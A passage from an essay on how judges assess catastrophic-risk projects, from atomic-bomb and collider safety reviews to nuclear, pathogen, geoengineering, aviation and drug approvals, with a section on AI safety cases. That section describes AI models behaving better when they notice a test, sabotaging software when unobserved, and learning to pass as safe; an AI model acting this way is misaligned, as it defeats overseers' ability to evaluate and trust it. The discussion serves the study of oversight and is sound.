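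The best-known calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. They wrote it in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it may not match the reasoning that reassured people before the test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would add energy to the hot air with how fast electrons would lose energy as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses.

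Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction, and that each reaction released as much energy as it could. Even with these assumptions, the energy lost exceeded the energy released at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce the temperatures at which it was smallest. At those temperatures, the electrons would also lose energy in another way that would stop the reaction.

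Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for a remote chance that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

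The scientists gave no probability, yet people often repeat that they put the risk at three in a million. That figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was much too large. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that he did say it and would have accepted a risk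 about that large.

Bethe's description of the risk changed. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". When a professor of radiation physics revived the three-in-a-million figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. Either answer would have justified going ahead with the test, but a judge would want to know which one the calculations supported.

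In March 1954 Los Alamos was wrong about another bomb, Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons when its designers had expected between four and eight. They understood the physics but had left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model, and that lithium supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. A judge in 1954 would have had little reason to trust the laboratory's yield estimate less than its conclusion that the atmosphere was safe.

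### Brookhaven and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might absorb the ordinary nuclei around it and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the risk, two from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one from Yale and one from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

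The best-known part of their answer is the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei such as iron, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, estimated that they strike iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second, at energies matching those of an older, weaker accelerator. That comes to about 10²⁸ collisions over the Moon's lifetime, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If one of the Moon's collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would now be strange matter.

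To apply this to RHIC, the reviewers had to allow for its higher energy and for gold being much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. They also had to allow for the strangelet's speed, because two beams meeting head-on can leave one almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would produce a fast one, which might break up before it stopped.

Another group of physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, tried to avoid the problem of speed by looking at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, they calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years was below two in 100 million. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted long enough to do harm at Brookhaven might still decay before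 it reached a star, and so would not make the star explode. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described possible flaws of this kind but noted that they did not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets impossible.

Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on those theoretical reasons. A disaster would require several unlikely things to be true at once, and they knew of no plausible argument for some of them. They added that no observation can put an upper limit on the risk if one is willing to assume arbitrarily strange physics.

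Kent mainly objected to how the physicists described their numbers. Dar's group wrote that its result made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. But if each ten-year period carried a risk of two in 100 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those 500 million years would be about 63 per cent. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, even the limit of two in 100 million allows an expected 120 deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

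He also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, under which a yearly risk of killing about five people is unacceptable if it exceeds one in a million. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard would require a risk of catastrophe well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the lives of future generations also counted, he put the limit at 10⁻²².

The Brookhaven reviewers withdrew the reassuring phrases after Kent objected, and said in the new version that they would not decide how much risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never asked the government to reconsider its permission in light of the revised text. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that none of this implies RHIC was dangerous. An upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it, and Kent said that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. The reviewers probably reached the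 right verdict, but they were poor judges of what their own evidence showed. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed an experiment, so that the experts would know what they had to prove.

### Black holes at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had to answer similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) was the first review. Five of the six scientists who wrote it worked at universities or institutes in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany, and the sixth worked at CERN.

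Theorists had recently suggested that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a tiny black hole every second. The 2003 panel replied that the black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody has observed this evaporation. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal dispute over the collider, describes how the panel's reply came to look weaker. Physicists had taken William Unruh's earlier work as proof of Hawking's prediction, but in 2004 he and a colleague wrote that whether real black holes evaporate "remains an open question". Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to. But CERN now needed an argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong.

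Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision had struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. About 10¹⁷ collisions would take place in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the equivalent of its whole programme had already happened about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun. Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's Theory Division, though according to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, a committee of external scientists endorsed their review.

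Speed again weakened the comparison with cosmic rays. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast, and if it had no electric charge it might pass through the Earth, whereas one made at the LHC might stay. The reviewers turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even uncharged black holes. If black holes could form, survive and grow quickly, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see, and if they grew slowly, the Earth would last for billions of years anyway.

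This is a better argument than the one from 2003 because it no longer depends on a single theory. To threaten the Earth, the black holes would have to avoid evaporating, lose their charge by some unknown process, and still leave dense stars intact. CERN improved its case under pressure, partly from critics whose arguments were bad. One of them, the chaos theorist Otto Rössler, calculated that a black hole might take slightly more than five years to destroy the Earth. A physicist asked by CERN to reply dismissed his reasoning as invalid, but if Rössler had been right, a successful first day would not have shown that the collider was safe.

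### Allowing for a bad argument

Suppose a panel reports that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the panel's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. Then:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

The panel's figure of 10⁻⁹ is *P*(*X*|*A*). Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The first term is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, so the total is just over one in a million. This is about 1,000 times the panel's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the panel lowered its figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

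The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The argument about exploding stars had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

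When RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that the Earth's survival showed the collider was safe. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the flawed argument had reached a true conclusion.

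The formula's main weakness is that its second term is hard to estimate. Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and the one in 1,000 above is invented. Someone who shares Bethe's view of the atmosphere might put that chance close to zero, which would make the total tiny again. Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to use such a low number should have to defend it. For the LHC, they show that if 1,000 expected deaths were the most anyone would accept, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They could not find a reason to be that confident, and wanted more work done before the collider started.

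This reasoning does not forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. With a new kind of collision or a new kind of mind, people can describe how the harm might happen.

The formula also implies that a second, independent argument would improve judges' evidence far more than another decimal place. If two independent arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of both being flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk in the example would fall to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team argue that the project is dangerous while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. *Judicial Review of Uncertain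 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's 2008 reviewers, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough for a judge to use a number that small.

### What a judge of an AI model has to go on

CERN's reviewers could point to cosmic rays, which cause natural collisions far more energetic than the collider's own. Judges of a frontier AI model have no more capable systems to study. All their evidence comes from weaker models, and the developer is training the new model because it expects abilities the weaker ones lacked.

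LA-602 exaggerated the danger and still showed that it was small. Judges also lack a good way to do this for an AI model. The closest equivalent would be to assume that the model will try its hardest to do harm, and then show that it would fail. *We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, lists four arguments that a safety case could make. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or, if it is able, that controls would stop it, or, if the controls might fail, that the model is trustworthy. For much more powerful systems, the developer might have to rely on the advice of other AIs that people have reason to believe.

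The first argument is the closest to LA-602's, but it becomes less plausible as models improve. After the OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face's systems, it would be hard to argue that the best models cannot break into a computer. The second argument depends on isolation and monitoring, which have failed before. The third requires judges to know what the model would do when nobody was watching, and the fourth requires them to know the same about another AI.

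When GPT-4 was a leading model, Janků and colleagues described AI safety cases as being in their infancy. Researchers have since worked out in more detail how to construct them, including in the 2026 papers on structure and evidence described earlier. A better structure makes missing evidence easier to spot but does not supply it. Developers also know which answer they want when they write a safety case, and Ord and colleagues warn that this makes people more likely to reach that answer.

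Most of the evidence comes from tests in which developers and outside testers ask a model to find a flaw in software or to help with a dangerous experiment, and record how often it succeeds. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows much less, because a tester with better instructions or tools might have got a different result. Janků and colleagues add that current safety methods often suppress a dangerous ability rather than remove it, so a refusal during a test is weak evidence that the ability is gone.

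Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score measures its behaviour under observation. Testers can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model will probably be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use.

Tests can also become too easy. If a model completes nearly every task in a set, testers learn that its ability is at least that high, but not how much higher. This has happened with some of the tests used to track the most capable models, for which a judge would most want an upper limit. The tests may also measure the wrong thing. In September 2026, Stanford HAI announced research finding that the standard tests used to rank AI models often do not measure what they are supposed to.

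Kochenderfer, who helped to create a system that stops aircraft colliding, says in the interview that his team often runs huge numbers of simulations before finding one failure. They need many failures to estimate how often a system fails, and there is still "no hard guarantee" that the simulation has not missed something. Similarly, if an AI model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, a judge can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate under the same conditions is below about one in 1,000. If that model answers ten million requests a day, it could still fail about 10,000 times a day.

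He recommends starting with simulation, then deploying on a small scale and expanding gradually, as the driverless-taxi company Waymo did in San Francisco. This works only if the early failures are small.

The Ord formula affects AI differently from colliders, because *P*(not *A*) hardly matters when the claimed risk is already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities of disaster people give for AI are very far from tiny. Those probabilities are rough judgements by experts who disagree, but the paper replies that somebody has to decide anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. The formula matters more when a developer claims that a particular model is very safe. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the case is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then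 about one in 1,000. I invented these numbers, but a 10 per cent chance of a flaw does not seem high to me given the state of the evidence.

On this evidence, judges can sometimes recognise an unsafe model, because one bad result can be enough. They are much worse at establishing that a model is safe, and this gets harder as models become more capable. A careful approval may still be reasonable for models only slightly more capable than those already widely used. I think the people who say no one can yet approve a superhuman system are right about the evidence available in 2026, whether or not a ban is justified.

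### What would settle the dispute

Judges could measure their skill by reviewing models whose flaws were already known to someone else. One team would train a large set of models and plant a hidden harmful tendency in some of them, such as sabotaging software only when nobody seemed to be checking. The judges would not be told how many models had been altered, and would approve or refuse each one with the time and access that a real review allows. The team could then count false approvals and false refusals directly, which was impossible in the physics cases.

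The judges would need a long series of successes. Suppose half the models were rigged and the judges never refused a safe one. For an approved model to have at most a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, they could miss only about one rigged model in 100. If they caught all 50 rigged models in a test, they could be 95 per cent confident only that their true miss rate was below about 6 per cent. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

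If judges could repeatedly tell safe models from unsafe ones, including models more capable than any they had practised on, it would be hard to argue that nobody could meaningfully approve the next, more capable model. If they did little better than chance, supporters of licensing would have to accept that an honest licensing board would refuse nearly everything, and opponents would have to explain how builders could tell the difference when independent judges with the same evidence could not.

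Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so before each large training run, judges should also have to publish a forecast of what the model will be able to do and how it might misbehave. A series of accurate forecasts would show that the judges understand how models change as they grow. One dangerous ability that nobody had forecast would count heavily against them. Neither planted faults nor forecasts could fully test the judges on a model cleverer than they are, because such a model might learn to pass as safe.

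## Do reviewers stay independent, and do their verdicts bind?

Judges who can recognise a dangerous project still cannot stop it if the builder never shows it to them or is free to ignore their verdict. Five reviews outside AI, of a nuclear reactor, genetic research, dangerous pathogens, a climate experiment and an airliner, had very different outcomes. The differences had less to do with the judges' ability than with who chose and paid them, where they got their information, and what the builder could do while they were deciding.

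### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a consortium called the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a nuclear reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium at least as fast as it uses up fuel. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Two months earlier, an experiment had partly melted the core of EBR-I, the small government reactor that first showed breeding worked.

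The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both licensed and promoted reactors. It relied for safety advice on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose outside experts it chose and paid. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), a history written for the agency that inherited the AEC's safety work, describes the committee's letter of 6 June 1956 about a company's planned reactor. The members saw "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at the proposed site without public hazard. They doubted that research would provide the missing information before the company wanted to start the reactor, and the most cautious of them wanted a full-scale prototype at a remote site first.

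The AEC issued the permit anyway on 4 August, after a vote of three to one. The company could build the reactor but not run it until it had solved the safety problems. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would normally require an applicant to meet reasonable safety requirements before issuing a permit, but he feared that waiting would delay an important programme. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a House subcommittee in June that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August.

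The AEC's licensing staff, who recommended the permit, could not do their own research. They got most of their information from the company, the safeguards committee and the AEC division that was developing reactors. The public got much less information. In mid-June the head of licensing, Harold Price, gave the company a copy of the committee's letter, but in July the AEC refused to give one to the governor of Michigan and asked Congress to keep its copy confidential. It released the letter in October, after three trade unions with members in the area demanded a hearing.

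The unions got their hearing, but construction continued. Price warned the AEC's consultants that testifying voluntarily might violate conflict-of-interest law, and no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. During the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million worth of research and other help. The unions argued that the money already invested in the reactor would create irresistible pressure to run it. The AEC dismissed this as absurd and confirmed the permit in 1959.

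*Atomic Energy Law*, a law review note, records that a federal appeals court then set the permit aside. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The permit only allowed the company to build the reactor, and the Court held that the AEC could leave its full safety finding until the company asked to run it.

By October 1962, experience with fast reactors in Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had removed the earlier reservations of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962). The committee accepted operation at up to one two-hundredth of full power, and the company later raised the power in stages.

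On 5 October 1966 part of the core melted. A piece of zirconium had come loose from a liner, which the designers had added late as a safety measure, and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. Nobody was hurt, and the containment held. In 1956 the committee had worried most about a different problem, an instability. But one member, Harvey Brooks of Harvard, had written that summer that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that the main purpose of a prototype was to reduce them. Later research had answered the committee's specific questions but had not removed the general risk of surprises.

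### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Scientists in the field had called their own moratorium two years earlier. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that in July the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The council also set up a board to review them.

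The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents as the members, among them a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. In his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he said he had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because they disagreed about the hazards and he thought it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds. The members could ask the universities for reports and laboratory plans, and hire consultants with his approval, but they could only advise the city.

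None of the board's members had done research in biology. According to Cambridge Day, they ran the board like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months and hearing both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

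The council made the recommendations law on 7 February, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The law barred experiments too dangerous for the second-strictest type of laboratory and created a standing committee of five to oversee the rest. The Economist's *One city’s concern* put the delay to the universities' research at seven months.

This review worked well, and the board's lack of expertise did less damage than one might expect. Scientists were divided, so the members could hear experts challenge each side's claims. A similar board would have more trouble if nearly all the experts worked for the builder. The board also gave its approval, so nobody found out how the universities would have responded to a refusal.

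### Research on dangerous pathogens

Since 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has had a special review for proposals to work with "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs that researchers have made more dangerous and that might cause a pandemic. The reviewers belong to the department that would pay for the work. They see a proposal only if the agency that might fund it, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), refers it to them.

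The reviewers have seen very few proposals. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported in 2023 that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had reviewed three in more than five years, all of them from NIH. The review ended in a recommendation that the funding agency did not have to follow. By July 2025 the total was four, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that researchers changed or cut parts of three projects to make them acceptable and that the fourth got no money.

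NIH officials said they supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. Most of those would not have met the test for the special review, so a total of four might be about right, but nobody outside the agencies can tell. Under the rule described in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an agency must refer any proposal that is "reasonably anticipated" to involve such a pathogen. GAO's auditors found that this wording "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. As a result, HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

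The low total may also understate the review's effect. Before referring a proposal, a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute can let the researchers choose between facing the department's review and removing the part that would trigger it. Researchers may have dropped some dangerous experiments at this stage, and nobody would have counted them.

GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria. By December 2025 HHS had done neither. Meanwhile, an executive order in May 2025 had called for a stricter policy and for suspending federal funding of this kind of dangerous research until the policy was ready. NIH suspended its funding in June. When GAO published its report in January 2026, HHS was still waiting for the new policy. The suspension stops work without a review of each project,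 but officials still have to decide which projects it covers, so the problem of referral remains. Neither the review nor the suspension covers research that uses only private money. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board and require agencies to get its approval before funding high-risk research, which would be much closer to a green-light review.

### SCoPEx

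Harvard's SCoPEx project was a small step towards solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight away. The researchers wanted to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. That much dust could hardly have hurt anyone, but people objected to what the research might lead to.

In 2019 Harvard set up an advisory committee of outsiders, chaired by Louise Bedsworth, a California state official. Its first big decision concerned a flight planned for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The flight would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing any dust. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that nobody had consulted them and that the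 committee had no Swedish member.

On 31 March the committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden, and the researchers agreed. This showed that the committee would refuse the university that appointed it. But the recommendation may not have been what stopped the flight, because the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, pulled out at the same time. SCoPEx never flew, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project was over.

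### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had clear legal power to keep the 737 MAX on the ground, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. Under an arrangement dating from 2009, Boeing selected, paid and managed the engineers who approved parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that, in 2013, Boeing staff had discussed not describing MCAS as a new function, because doing so might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a settlement in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those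 officials, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. After the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people, FAA analysts estimated that there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after most other countries had, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

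The House committee also published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who did FAA work said they had perceived undue pressure. There is still a serious case for delegation. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA power to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

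### How a review weakens

| Case | Who judged | Who chose and paid them | Verdict | What happened next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fermi 1** | Outside reactor experts | The AEC, which also promoted reactors | Too little evidence of safety | The AEC let the company build; the core partly melted in 1966 | The AEC could overrule them |
| **Cambridge** | Residents | The city chose them; they were volunteers | Go ahead, with limits | The council made the limits law | They relied on others for expertise |
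| **Pathogens** | HHS reviewers | HHS, which also funds the research | Three projects changed, one not funded | A general suspension in 2025 | Funders decided what to refer |
| **SCoPEx** | Outside advisers | Harvard | Postpone the flight | It never took place | They could only advise |
| **737 MAX** | The FAA and Boeing employees | The government and Boeing | Safe to fly | Two crashes killed 346 people | Boeing did much of the checking |

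Failing to refer a project is the hardest of these weaknesses to detect, because it leaves no verdict to criticise. The pathogen review shows the danger most clearly, although nobody has proved that it missed a particular project. Boeing's treatment of MCAS was similar on a smaller scale. The FAA reviewed the aircraft, but Boeing influenced which parts looked new enough to deserve attention.

Judges who do see the whole project may know only what its builder tells them. The AEC's staff had this problem at Fermi 1, and so did the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn about the MAX. Delegating checks to the builder's employees makes the problem worse, because their manager wants the product finished. The Cambridge board avoided relying only on the universities by listening to critics who did not need their permission to speak.

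Overruling the judges can be legitimate. Brooks thought the safeguards committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide how much risk was worth taking. Somebody answerable to the public has to make that decision. The AEC was a poor choice because it was also promoting the reactor, and it kept the committee's advice from the people who would live beside the reactor.

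Reviews did not reliably work better when the judges had more legal power. The FAA had the most, while the Cambridge board and the SCoPEx committee could only advise, yet the advice of both was followed. In those two cases the disputed work stopped until the judges had finished. On Lake Erie the company kept building through nearly five years of hearings and appeals, so each month made a refusal more expensive. The universities also had little to lose by waiting, whereas Boeing had thousands of orders and a rival aircraft to compete with. The committees and outside evaluators that AI companies have set up are closer to the FAA's position than the Cambridge board's, since a delay could cost those companies billions of dollars.

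### Testing whether a review body is independent

Rules about appointments and fees help, but they do not prove that judges are independent. Harvard appointed the SCoPEx committee and still got a refusal. The conduct of the judges and the builder is better evidence, and an outsider could check several parts of it.

An inspector could check a random sample of the projects that the builder or funder had decided not to refer to the judges, to see whether any should have been referred. If the inspector examined 60 and found no mistakes, the public could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the unreferred projects should have gone to the judges. HHS could do this with NIH's grants in a single year.

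Another test would be to give the same safety cases to two panels, one appointed in the usual way and one that the builders had no part in choosing or paying. Neither panel would know the other's verdicts. If the usual panel approved many more projects, it would probably be favouring the builders. One panel's approval rate shows very little on its own, because a panel that approves everything may have received only safe projects.

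The judges' records should also show which faults they found themselves. If the builder disclosed every fault on file, the judges were probably just checking paperwork. It also matters what happens to judges who say no. When Thomas Murray's term ended in 1957, President Eisenhower did not reappoint him. Murray was the only commissioner who had voted against the Fermi 1 permit, but he had quarrelled with Strauss over much else, so the vote may not have been the reason. But if dissenters regularly lost their posts, their successors would notice.

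The best evidence would be a refusal that the builder obeyed despite a large loss. None of the five cases includes such a refusal made before anybody had died. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide qualifies. The company that wanted to sell the drug repeatedly pressed her to approve it and complained to her superiors, but the FDA did not overrule her.

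## What does refusing or delaying a safe project cost?

Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide would have harmed American patients little even if the drug had been safe, because it was a sedative and doctors had others. But refusing a safe drug for a fatal disease leads to deaths, and so can delaying a reactor that would have replaced a coal-fired power station. Judges strict enough to stop dangerous projects will sometimes stop good ones too. How often this happens depends partly on how many judges have to agree.

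### When a second veto is worth having

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of combining judges who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. Suppose one judge approves 90 per cent of safe projects and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and a second judge with the same approval rates reviews the same projects independently.

| Who must approve? | Safe projects approved | Unsafe projects approved |
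|---|---|---|
| **One judge** | 90% | 20% |
| **Both judges** | 81% | 4% |
| **Either judge** | 99% | 36% |

Giving the second judge a veto stops most of the unsafe projects that the first would have let through, but it nearly doubles the number of safe projects refused. If 1 per cent of projects are unsafe, then out of 10,000 projects the second veto stops 16 more unsafe ones and 891 more safe ones. The second veto is worth having only if those 16 would have done more harm than the 891 would have done good, which means an unsafe project must do at least 56 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

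More generally, let *p* be the share of projects that are unsafe, and let a judge approve a fraction *s* of safe projects and *u* of unsafe ones. With *H* for the harm and *L* for the lost gain, as before, the second veto is worth having when:

*H*/*L* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*s*(1 − *s*)]/[*u*(1 − *u*)]

The harm need only be about five times the gain if 10 per cent of projects are unsafe, but it must be more than 5,600 times the gain if one in 10,000 is.

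With these judges, whether a builder refused by the first should get to try the second depends on the same ratio of harm to gain. Allowing second tries would get 891 more safe projects approved, along with 16 more unsafe ones, so they are worth allowing only if the harm from an unsafe project is less than 56 times the gain from a safe one. A developer who can shop around among auditors would get a second try however great the harm.

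These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they read the same safety case and rely on the same tests. Suppose the second judge caught only eight of the 20 unsafe projects that the first had let through, instead of 16, and still refused as many safe ones. The harm would have to be about 111 times the gain to justify the second veto. If the second judge missed everything the first had missed, the second veto would stop only safe projects. A second judge is therefore much more useful if they have evidence that the first did not have.

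Judges also cost money and take time. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed the cost of further evaluation against the better decisions it produces, to find the best committee size and how many members should have to agree. For a dangerous technology, the main drawback of review is usually delay, because the project's benefits are lost in the meantime.

### What Kelsey stopped, and what she could not

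If Kelsey did not respond to a drug application within 60 days, the drug was automatically approved. Smithsonian Magazine reports that she recalled a drug going on sale this way at least once. Thalidomide was only the second application she had received, so she had no backlog and could read it properly. She found too few clinical reports, and most were testimonials from doctors. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she could not refuse the drug without proof that it was unsafe, and she had none. Instead, she kept asking the company for better evidence.

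West Germans were taking a million doses of thalidomide a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The company that had applied to sell the drug in the United States withdrew its application in the spring of 1962, after news of deformities in babies arrived from Europe. The Los Angeles Times (2015) gives an estimate of 10,000 affected babies worldwide.

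Kelsey could stop the company from selling thalidomide, but not from handing it out for research. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the company sent more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten women who took tablets from American sources in early pregnancy had deformed babies. An AI law that covered only public release would similarly miss models available only to a company's staff or selected customers.

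### The price of the 1962 drug law

The 1962 law required evidence that a drug worked, ended automatic approval, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Applications were already getting longer before the law. Seidman describes one company that submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and 430 for another in 1958. In 1968 it submitted about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what patients lost. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using the growth in prescriptions and in spending on doctors, he estimated that they would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962 without the law, so he blamed the law for the whole fall.

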